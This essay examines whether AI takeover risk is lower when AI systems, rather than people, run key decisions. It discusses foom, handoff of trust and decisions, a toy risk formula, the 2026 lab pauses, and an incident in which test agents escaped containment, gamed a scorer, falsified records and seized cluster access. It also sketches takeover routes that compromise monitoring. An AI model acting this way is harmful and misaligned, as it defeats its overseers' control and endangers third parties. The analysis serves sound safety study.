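# Does the risk of an AI takeover depend on whether humans or AI systems are in charge?

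## What it means to be in charge, and two ways a takeover can happen

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or a small group of people, gains control over the world's future that others can no longer take back. People usually imagine it starting with humans in charge, who build an AI system that becomes more capable than they are and lose control of it. But people could also first build AI systems that are very capable without suddenly surpassing humans, find them useful, and let them do more and more of the work of running laboratories, companies and ministries. AI systems would then already be running the world by the time a stronger and more dangerous one was built. Would a takeover be less likely in that world, or would the danger be the same but come from different actors?

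Suppose an AI company must decide whether to train its next model. In one arrangement, a handful of executives and safety staff read the test results, argue about them, consider what competitors are doing, and vote. In the other, the company's current model reads the results, picks the new design, sets the safety tests and starts the training run, and the executives sign a summary. The second process produces a successor, meaning a more capable AI system that an earlier one built wholly or largely by itself, including an improved version of the earlier system.

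Under the second arrangement, in which AI systems are in charge, those systems might not take over themselves but could still build, or fail to stop, another system that does. This is takeover risk by proxy. Some people are reassured by the possibility that capable but non-explosive systems will already run most things by the time an explosive one becomes possible. Those systems would then be responsible for controlling the explosive one, and people would only need to make sure that they have good goals and the necessary tools. But the systems in charge would also be the most likely to build the explosive one, and being in charge would not by itself make them better than people at controlling it.

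### Foom, and systems that do not foom

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage take control, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

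Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided, as Vernor Vinge quotes him in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People often drop this condition when they repeat the argument. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines, rather than people, to design all the later ones, and he would not guess at their principles. In an earlier lecture, in 1959, he had thought that whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

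The slang word for such an explosion is "foom". An AI system works on improving itself or its successors, and its capability rises so fast that it leaves the rest of the world far behind. In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether to expect a foom. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts.

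In Yudkowsky's illustration, a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed c covers a distance x = ct, which grows linearly with time. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = kx, the distance grows as e^(kt), slowly at first and then very fast. On this view, human science resembles the first case more than people think, because scientists' discoveries don't improve the brains that make them. An AI system that uses its discoveries to improve its own design resembles the second case.

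The feedback has to be strong enough, though. Kaj Sotala gives an example in his summary of the debate for the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume. Suppose a system makes one of its own parts 50% better. If that part accounts for 5% of the system's performance, the whole system improves by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the part accounts for half, the whole system improves by 25% and is much more likely to find another improvement. Yudkowsky compared this with a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average and sustains itself otherwise. He therefore forecast a curve that is "either flat" or "FOOM", depending on which side of a threshold the system falls.

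Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a counterexample. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help them build better tools. They gave the first public demonstration of the mouse and worked on hypertext and video conferencing years before anyone else, but lost most of their funding in the early 1970s without gaining a lasting lead. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He added that the economy is already full of self-reinforcing loops (more people make more inventions, cheaper transport makes larger markets), and none of them has let one party take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart could speed up copying and pasting but could not improve the brain that had to think of the sentences.

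Hanson gave a less than 1% chance, and Yudkowsky a more than 10% chance, that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson described the scenario as taking days to weeks and still found it unlikely, partly because the AI systems of the time did almost no work on improving themselves. That reason is weaker now, because AI companies use their systems for a growing part of their coding and research, although they still need people for it. Nobody hand-codes the leading systems any more, either. Sotala's 5% and 50% have held up better than the rest of the debate because they replace a dispute about analogies with a question people can investigate, namely how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI.

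A non-foomy system is a capable AI system that does not go through such a rise. People use the idea in three senses, which differ in how much safety they provide.

The system may be unable to improve itself. Sotala describes a mind that does many tasks well but cannot handle changes to its own design, so it gets better only as fast as its researchers improve it. Yudkowsky thought this less likely than an intelligence explosion but could not rule it out. Such a system can't become dangerous by improving itself, but if it is in charge of a laboratory, it can still order the training of a different system without this limitation.

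A system may also be able to improve itself but choose not to. The 2026 post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines AI systems in charge that stay near human intelligence because nobody, including the systems themselves, can vouch for how they would behave if they were more intelligent. This restraint depends on a motive, which may change, and it doesn't stop a rival's system from continuing to improve itself.

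The system may also improve slowly. Hanson expected something close to this for machine intelligence in general. He thought growth might be fast by today's economic standards, with innovations spreading among many firms so that none got far ahead. Slow improvement gives everyone else time to notice trouble and respond, but we can infer little from it about where the process ends. Experiments in which AI systems train, repair and study other AI systems could help show which of these descriptions fits the systems of 2026.

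### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

"In charge" needs to be defined as carefully as "foom". In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft published on 16 March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario AI 2027, distinguishes two things that people often confuse. Trust-handoff is the point after which AI systems could take over if they tried, so people rely on them not to try. Decision-handoff is the point after which AI systems make the important decisions in practice, regardless of who formally approves them.

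Handoffs of trust and of decisions can both be small. Kokotajlo handed off some trust when he had the programming assistant Claude Code write most of a codebase. He knew that it could have planted security holes he would not notice, and he assumed that it had not. He handed off some decisions when he stopped choosing the file structure himself and began to accept whatever the assistant proposed unless it was clearly absurd.

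He takes his large-scale examples from AI 2027, a fictional chronicle of the coming years. In September 2027 of that story, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 work inside an AI company. They have played a large part in securing the network they run on, and they are designing their own successor. The humans still give the orders, but if Agent-4 is disloyal, the humans have probably already lost. By July 2028, in the story's happier ending, a set of American superintelligences negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, with the approval of a human Oversight Committee. The committee could object, but each time it did so before, the systems explained why it was wrong and it agreed. Someone who wants to predict what such a country will do next should study the systems rather than the committee.

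The order in which humans hand over trust and decisions also matters. Kokotajlo thinks that trust usually goes first and decisions later, possibly much later. AI systems could in principle make every decision while being monitored so well that they could not seize power if they tried, but he finds this hard to picture in practice. He guesses, without confidence, that the powerful will hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after the human has become an obstacle.

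Under the post, a commenter named Onni called both terms "slippery". A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them, yet nobody describes the board as having handed over trust. Similarly, the working class could expropriate the shareholders tomorrow if it acted as one. Onni also pointed out that the post treats a scheme in which many different AI systems watch one another both as a way never to hand over trust and as one extreme of having handed it over. A person could then defend the mild claim that the systems could take over if they all conspired, and move without noticing to the strong claim that people are bound to make a very risky handoff.

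Kokotajlo liked the comparison with human society, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms, and asked for better ones. He denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that they should be easier to measure. Onni proposed asking how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI system rather than spread across several competing ones. Another commenter raised a different concern, that a president who makes every decision himself on the basis of AI-written briefings may in effect have handed those decisions to the AI.

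Onni is right that the handoff doesn't happen at a clear moment. Kokotajlo agrees, and calls both kinds spectra. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the same continuum, from treating AI systems as worst-case schemers to trusting them with everything, with partial and task-by-task versions in between. The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks, because ten thousand copies of one model may well share the same flaw, whereas ten thousand employees rarely want to commit the same crime at the same time. Onni's question about one system or several is the important one for that reason.

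Delegating everything is also different in kind from delegating one task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty about three properties of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to those of the person delegating, and which problems it can reach and solve. For a single problem, a person may sensibly accept an agent whose aims differ somewhat from their own because it is more capable. Being willing to hand over any problem is far more demanding. It requires total trust in the agent's beliefs even if its values match the person's, and if the values do differ, the difference must be very small. A hospital can reasonably let an imperfect AI system dose patients, even though the same imperfections could make that system unfit to govern.

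### Two meanings of humanity's alignment

If AI systems in charge have to be aligned, people in charge presumably do too. For people, "aligned" covers two different things. One is how good their values are, meaning whether they want a future worth having. The other is how well they act together on the values they have.

A group can easily have good values without good coordination, or the reverse. For example, the leaders of two AI companies might both prefer to go slowly but race because neither trusts the other to stop. Their values are fine, but they get a result neither wanted. A movement with cruel aims, by contrast, can be united and well organised.

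What one should expect from a handoff depends on this distinction. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems in charge might slow things down within a couple of weeks because the pace of progress would frighten them. The people before them were also frightened but did not manage to slow down. The post attributes the difference to AI systems' skill at acting together. They may negotiate better and be more credible partners, for example because others can inspect their code. The argument does not depend on AI systems having better values. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that the United States and China might use suitably trained AI systems to enforce an agreement that neither would trust the other's leaders to keep.

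The part about inspecting code is doubtful. A commenter on the handoff post pointed out that developers train today's AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so the systems cannot read their own workings, let alone a rival's. AI systems could negotiate better without this ability, but they might need it to trust each other. Coordination also helps systems pursue whatever aims they have, so AI systems with the wrong aims are worse to live under if they coordinate well.

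### The two routes as a sum

Let d be the chance that those in charge, whether people or AI systems, seize power themselves. If they do not, let b be the chance that they build a more powerful system or permit others to build one, and m the chance that this system, once it exists, takes over. The total risk of a takeover is

R = d + (1 − d)·b·m

The factor (1 − d) is needed because a takeover can happen by the second route only if one has not already happened by the first. The chance that no takeover happens is 1 − R = (1 − d)(1 − b·m), since those in charge must not take over, and then either no stronger system appears or the one that appears does not take over.

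The numbers below are invented. They serve to show how the parts work against each other, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Who is in charge | d | b | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| AI systems | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| AI systems, less trustworthy | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

In the first row, people are unlikely to seize power themselves, though a general or a company head with an obedient AI system might. But they race, so a stronger system is likely, and they are not very good at making it safe. What they build or permit accounts for all but 0.02 of their total risk of 0.255. In the second row, AI systems are five times as likely to seize power themselves (d = 0.10), but their total is only 0.19 because they build less readily and more carefully. Takeover risk by proxy makes up 0.09 of that total. If their d were 0.20, their total would be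 higher than the total for people. The two totals are equal when d + (1 − d) × 0.10 = 0.255, which gives a d of about 0.17.

So the case for putting AI systems in charge depends entirely on b·m. If their b and m are the same as people's, they are worse than people at any d above 0.02, and at a d of 0.10 their total is 0.32. Such systems would therefore need more than good intentions towards humans, which keep d low. They would also have to be better than people at not building dangerous things, at stopping others from building them, or at successor alignment, the problem of making a successor pursue its intended goals.

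The sum also gives a value of R for the interval Kokotajlo expects, after people have handed over trust but before they have handed over decisions. Either AI systems or people could seize power during that interval, so the combined d is about 0.12. People would still be choosing the next system, so b and m keep their human values of 0.8 and 0.3. R is then 0.33, higher than in any row of the table.

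The product b·m is exact if m is the chance of a takeover given that the system gets built, but then changing b may also change m. Rulers who refuse only the riskiest projects lower both, while a ban that stops every careful laboratory but misses the reckless ones lowers b and raises m. The value of d also depends on the other terms. The handoff post notes that misaligned AI systems would also fear successors that don't share their aims, which gives them a reason to hold back, but that they would probably have to increase their capabilities faster and further to disempower humanity before anyone detects them. The calculation also covers only one round. A successor that behaves well may be in charge next and face the same choice, or the AI systems may hand control back to people.

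Some takeovers are also worse than others, but R gives them all the same weight. Suppose that AI systems with nearly human values would do half as much harm by seizing power as the unknown thing they might otherwise have let loose. Weighted by harm, the untrustworthy systems in the last row then score 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.18. People still score about 0.25, even if a human seizure of power is also given half weight, so the order reverses again.

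## Humans in charge: the decisions of 2026 to pause or continue

The calculation above used an invented value of 0.8 for b, the chance that people build a stronger system or let somebody else build one. The events of 2026 give some idea of the real value. Several times that year, the heads of AI companies had to decide whether to continue training after their systems did dangerous things nobody had asked for.

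### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, expected people to handle such decisions badly. He saw a more than 90% chance, within our lifetimes, of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He reasoned that many separate things have to go right to avoid ruin.

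There must be some way to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, a leading organisation must know of it and accept it, and that organisation must have time to make its system safe. Soares thought it would have time only if it were several years ahead of everyone else, or if every organisation able to build AGI were very cautious and took care not to pressure the others. Governments must also not interfere.

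The technical work has to succeed too. Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The organisations must also tell real solutions from fake ones under time pressure, listen to people who notice warning signs, and keep their key ideas from leaking. A leak could cut a three-year lead to six months.

The conditions about time and pressure mostly concern b in the earlier sum, and the technical ones concern m, the chance that the new system takes over once it exists.

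A long list like this can make disaster look more certain than it is. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%, provided they are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on how competent people turn out to be. Each has a 98% chance if people are competent and a 62% chance if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all ten go right is about 41%.

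Soares raises this objection himself and accepts it. He answers that people have shown very little of the competence that everything depends on. He also grants that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution would make coordination less necessary. One commenter on the post pointed out that Soares assumes in his list that an early rogue AGI would win. Another said that he leaves out the possibility of a warning followed by a huge effort to avert disaster.

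Four years before AI companies received a warning, Soares argued that one probably would not help much. He said that the pandemic had been a warning too, and that the American government had responded by banning private tests and telling citizens not to use protective equipment.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies had loosened their own rules by then. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders could have kept the pledge, but a company that stops alone may fall behind those that continue.

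In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described what the company had and had not stopped. Much of this concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. The table also includes a further pause in September.

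| When | What OpenAI stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited way of executing code, available again "fairly quickly" | Until OpenAI had cleared each piece of work separately |
| July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research that met the new controls | Two weeks |
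| August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Products for customers | 11 days |

OpenAI's managers decided both to pause and when to resume. The attack and the results from Astra were reasons to stop. But pausing had drawbacks: OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He may have meant better defences as much as faster progress.

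Anthropic, which had seen less severe incidents of the same kind, halted external cyber evaluations over the summer and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's rules allowed it to release such a model with stronger safeguards, which OpenAI judged that it had. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI then released Astra, and its safety overview of the model (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had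 ever broadly deployed.

Astra had improved a lot, but OpenAI's research environment was still not secure. The company had restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 20 September it found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped again.

This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The one lasting change is that its frontier models now train with stored copies of web pages and no live connection, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI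 resumes AI training without live internet*.

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but the company called that an aspiration. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes.

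People made all these decisions, but with much help from AI systems. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). Automated investigators decided which activity looked suspicious enough to alert staff, and agents ran the tests before the October restart. OpenAI expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its managers were therefore already in nearly the same position as the president with AI-written briefings. They could still say no, but they relied on information from AI systems to decide when they should.

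### Calls to slow the whole industry

Between OpenAI's August and September pauses, Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked everyone to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building the next generation, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly such systems could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

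His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. "Pacing", a word from the title of a July open letter, did not mean halting training or technical progress.

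Amodei thought that a pause in 2023, when people first called for one, would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to work on in that time, including alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If he is right, one of Soares's conditions has become easier to meet, because researchers can now do some of the work on systems more like the dangerous ones.

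Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and left the other two steps to agreements with others. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who leads rival xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. All three companies had investors to consider. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a stock market listing, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

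In late September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have released it with extra monitoring but chose not to. This is the kind of restraint Musk described, and it protects the public from that model. But b counts systems that exist, whether or not they are released, and a company can use a withheld model to help build the next one.

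Governments could also have imposed limits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in late September, supported steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators but was voluntary. The president could have pressed for a binding law instead. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and on further talks. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not limit what either country builds.

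In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits would directly limit the feedback that could produce a foom. Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but legislators will decide whether the principles bind its competitors.

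### Competition, values and coordination

Events in 2026 partly support the view that people stop when they can see a danger. OpenAI paused twice in about two months, at considerable expense, and afterwards ended live internet access for its frontier training. Soares's comparison with the pandemic was too gloomy in that respect. But the August pause ended too early, since the September incident came about three weeks after the largest run restarted.

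It is harder to show that competition caused the training to restart. OpenAI attributed its restarts to the security work it had finished, and that work was real. Anthropic's policy change in February is clearer evidence of competition, because it made a pause depend partly on how far behind its rivals were.

Competition can keep b high even among developers who would mostly prefer to stop. Suppose that five developers could each build the next system and that each independently has a 70% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so b is 0.83. If the five made one binding decision together, with the same 70% chance of holding back, b would be 0.30. The claim that AI systems would coordinate better than people matters so much because coordination can lower b this far without any change in the developers' values.

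Coordination could answer some of Amodei's objections to stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it infeasible because other developers would continue, and a reliable agreement could remove that objection. He gives three reasons why it is undesirable. The first is that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, which is also a coordination problem. The second is that AI will bring great benefits, which raises a question of values about how much risk to everyone is acceptable for the sake of, say, curing diseases sooner. The third is that he believes people can build AI safely, a factual claim that Soares would dispute.

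Earlier in the year, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had accused Amodei of committing himself to the race because others would go ahead regardless. Every company can use that justification, and if they all do, each is right that the others will go ahead. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good practices attractive to its rivals. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is a good example of a practice spreading. But evaluators can watch a company train a stronger model without slowing it down, and Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

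An agreement to slow down could also have drawbacks. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in his own name, warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* against measures that reduce competition among AI developers or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few, because they could concentrate power. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. In the sum, a pact among a handful of companies might lower b and raise d, the chance that those in charge seize power.

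Some of the failures had little to do with rivals. Before July, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. According to Fortune, it also failed to disclose an incident in which another group of its agents took over a German wiki page. It could have fixed both problems without an agreement with anyone. The monitoring gap looks like poor preparation, but the failure to disclose the wiki incident raises a question about the company's values, or at least its candour.

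Pauses of a few weeks barely change b, because the company still builds the system, only slightly later. They can lower m if the company uses the time well. With the invented numbers from the earlier table, cutting people's m from 0.3 to 0.2 while leaving their b at 0.8 lowers their total risk from about 0.26 to 0.18, just below the 0.19 for the more trustworthy AI systems. People could therefore match those systems by making their successors a third less likely to take over, without refusing to build any. Much of OpenAI's work during the pauses went into containment, which helps most while a model is in training. The company also extended its alignment training to more stages of the process. Whether that training works matters more for m, because a system may have years after its release to attempt a takeover.

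## Danger without self-improvement: the Hugging Face attack and the Sable scenario

An AI system might take over without first improving itself or building a stronger successor. The earlier calculation used invented values of d for this danger. We can't get a better estimate from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were being tested and weren't in charge of anything. But those agents did a great deal that nobody had asked for, without having improved themselves.

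### The attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Many of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

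OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, nearly all meant to work alone. Some that got stuck found a way to leave messages where others could read them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

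The agents organised themselves quickly. One gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR checked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, because the results might help the others.

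METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The group had become more capable although no model in it had changed. So a limit on how far each system can improve itself would not limit what a thousand copies can do together.

The attack ended partly by accident. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. One of these agents thought the service it had lost access to was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Others turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs, and the company later paused some of its training.

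### Cheating on a test compared with seizing power

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI attributes much of the attack to attempts to look up solutions, whereas METR found that most agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They could have submitted their flags on the first day, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

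METR used AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The motives included interest in the scorer (97 agents), interest in solutions or other agents' records (89), obtaining credentials or infrastructure that might be useful to everyone (66), and helping other agents (21).

These counts are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for METR, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture.

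Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. METR's findings mostly support the milder description. Agents falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. METR saw only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

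This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the credentials, computers and access that the agents collected to get a better score would also be useful in a takeover. The agents had no apparent plan to keep them after the test, and could not once Hugging Face revoked their access. AI systems in charge of a company or a ministry would already have such access, with permission, and would be much harder to cut off.

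Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing kinds of behaviour rather than giving a probability. In the route she describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and compromise the systems that should detect it. They then draw in newer, more capable models as the company trains them. As the company delegates more of its work, the hidden group gains control of the company and the models it develops next. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models.

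Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step within about six months. The later steps require people to keep supplying stronger models and handing over more work. In her account, agents that have not improved themselves begin the takeover, and stronger models complete it. She also notes that the July agents hardly tried to be stealthy, and she is not sure people will get another warning as clear.

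### Sable, and why a takeover might come first

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes an AI that does plan for the long term. A company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model, Sable, and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors. Sable thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each processor produces a hundred per second, for a total of more than a trillion. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all if each were worth one English word. The computing alone gives Sable more time to plan than any human opponent has.

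Readers disagree about whether Sable improves itself before or after it gains power, and the book has some of each. During the early run, Sable does not retrain itself, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further and tries to influence the result. It then spends a chapter expanding its power in the world before making itself superintelligent.

The order makes sense within the story because Sable, like its makers, does not yet know how to build a smarter mind that shares its goals. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, explains that the order was also chosen to give an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". It adds that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9. The page therefore treats a foom as entirely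 plausible, though the story reaches disaster without an early one.

The first AI system able to take over might be one that has never improved itself. Suppose a system has goals that its developers did not intend. If it changes its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it may end up with goals that it would reject today. To prevent that, it would have to understand its own mind well enough to predict the effect of each change, which human researchers cannot yet do for any large model. A system that could do this would be very capable, perhaps enough to take over without changing itself.

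Let T be the level of ability a system needs to take over, and S the level it needs to improve itself without changing its goals. The argument is that T is lower than S. Nobody has measured either, and both can change. Better computer security raises T, while letting AI systems run laboratories and ministries lowers it, because a system needs less skill to seize what it already operates. Progress in alignment research may lower S, since an AI system could use the same methods on its own successor. The claim becomes more plausible as people hand over more control, unless alignment research also lowers S quickly enough.

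There are good reasons to doubt that the order is fixed, though. A system could be excellent at machine learning but poor at strategy or persuasion. It could also become more powerful without changing its goals, by running more copies of itself or writing better tools, as the agents in July did. And its developers may improve it with its help, in which case a system trying to protect its goals would have to refuse or obstruct the work.

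### Barnett's case for learning from mistakes

According to the book, people get only one chance to align the system that could take over. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, replied in a discussion of the book that without a foom there will be no single system like that. He argued that developers can release imperfect models, observe how they fail and correct the next version. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in 2023. He said developers learned to avoid that behaviour in later models.

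Barnett compares the process to the genetic engineering of humans. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else. They would hold more and more of the wealth and the important offices, but there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman". At some point they could seize power by force if they all acted together, but Barnett thinks they would more likely gain it gradually, through ordinary economic and political processes, and he expects the same of AI systems.

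Defenders of the book answer that their argument concerns the first time people build something they could not control if it turned out to be misaligned, whether or not that takes one dramatic invention. Researchers may learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems, but they cannot practise on a system that would win a conflict with humans. Barnett doubts that any single system will be in that position, because he expects control to pass in waves.

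But a gradual process can also become irreversible, and people may not notice when it does. Every year, more jobs, investments and public services depend on AI, and stopping becomes more expensive. Opponents of a ban on AI development already point to how much of the stock market depends on AI investment, an argument that would have been weak a few years earlier. People might be able to correct each new system while gradually losing the ability to do without them. Kokotajlo's trust-handoff could happen this way, with no single release that anyone would have thought to block.

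The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for Barnett's view. OpenAI did learn from the failure, which is the kind of correction he has in mind. It found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

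They came late, however. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the later security incident did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected system and happened to erase the messages. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

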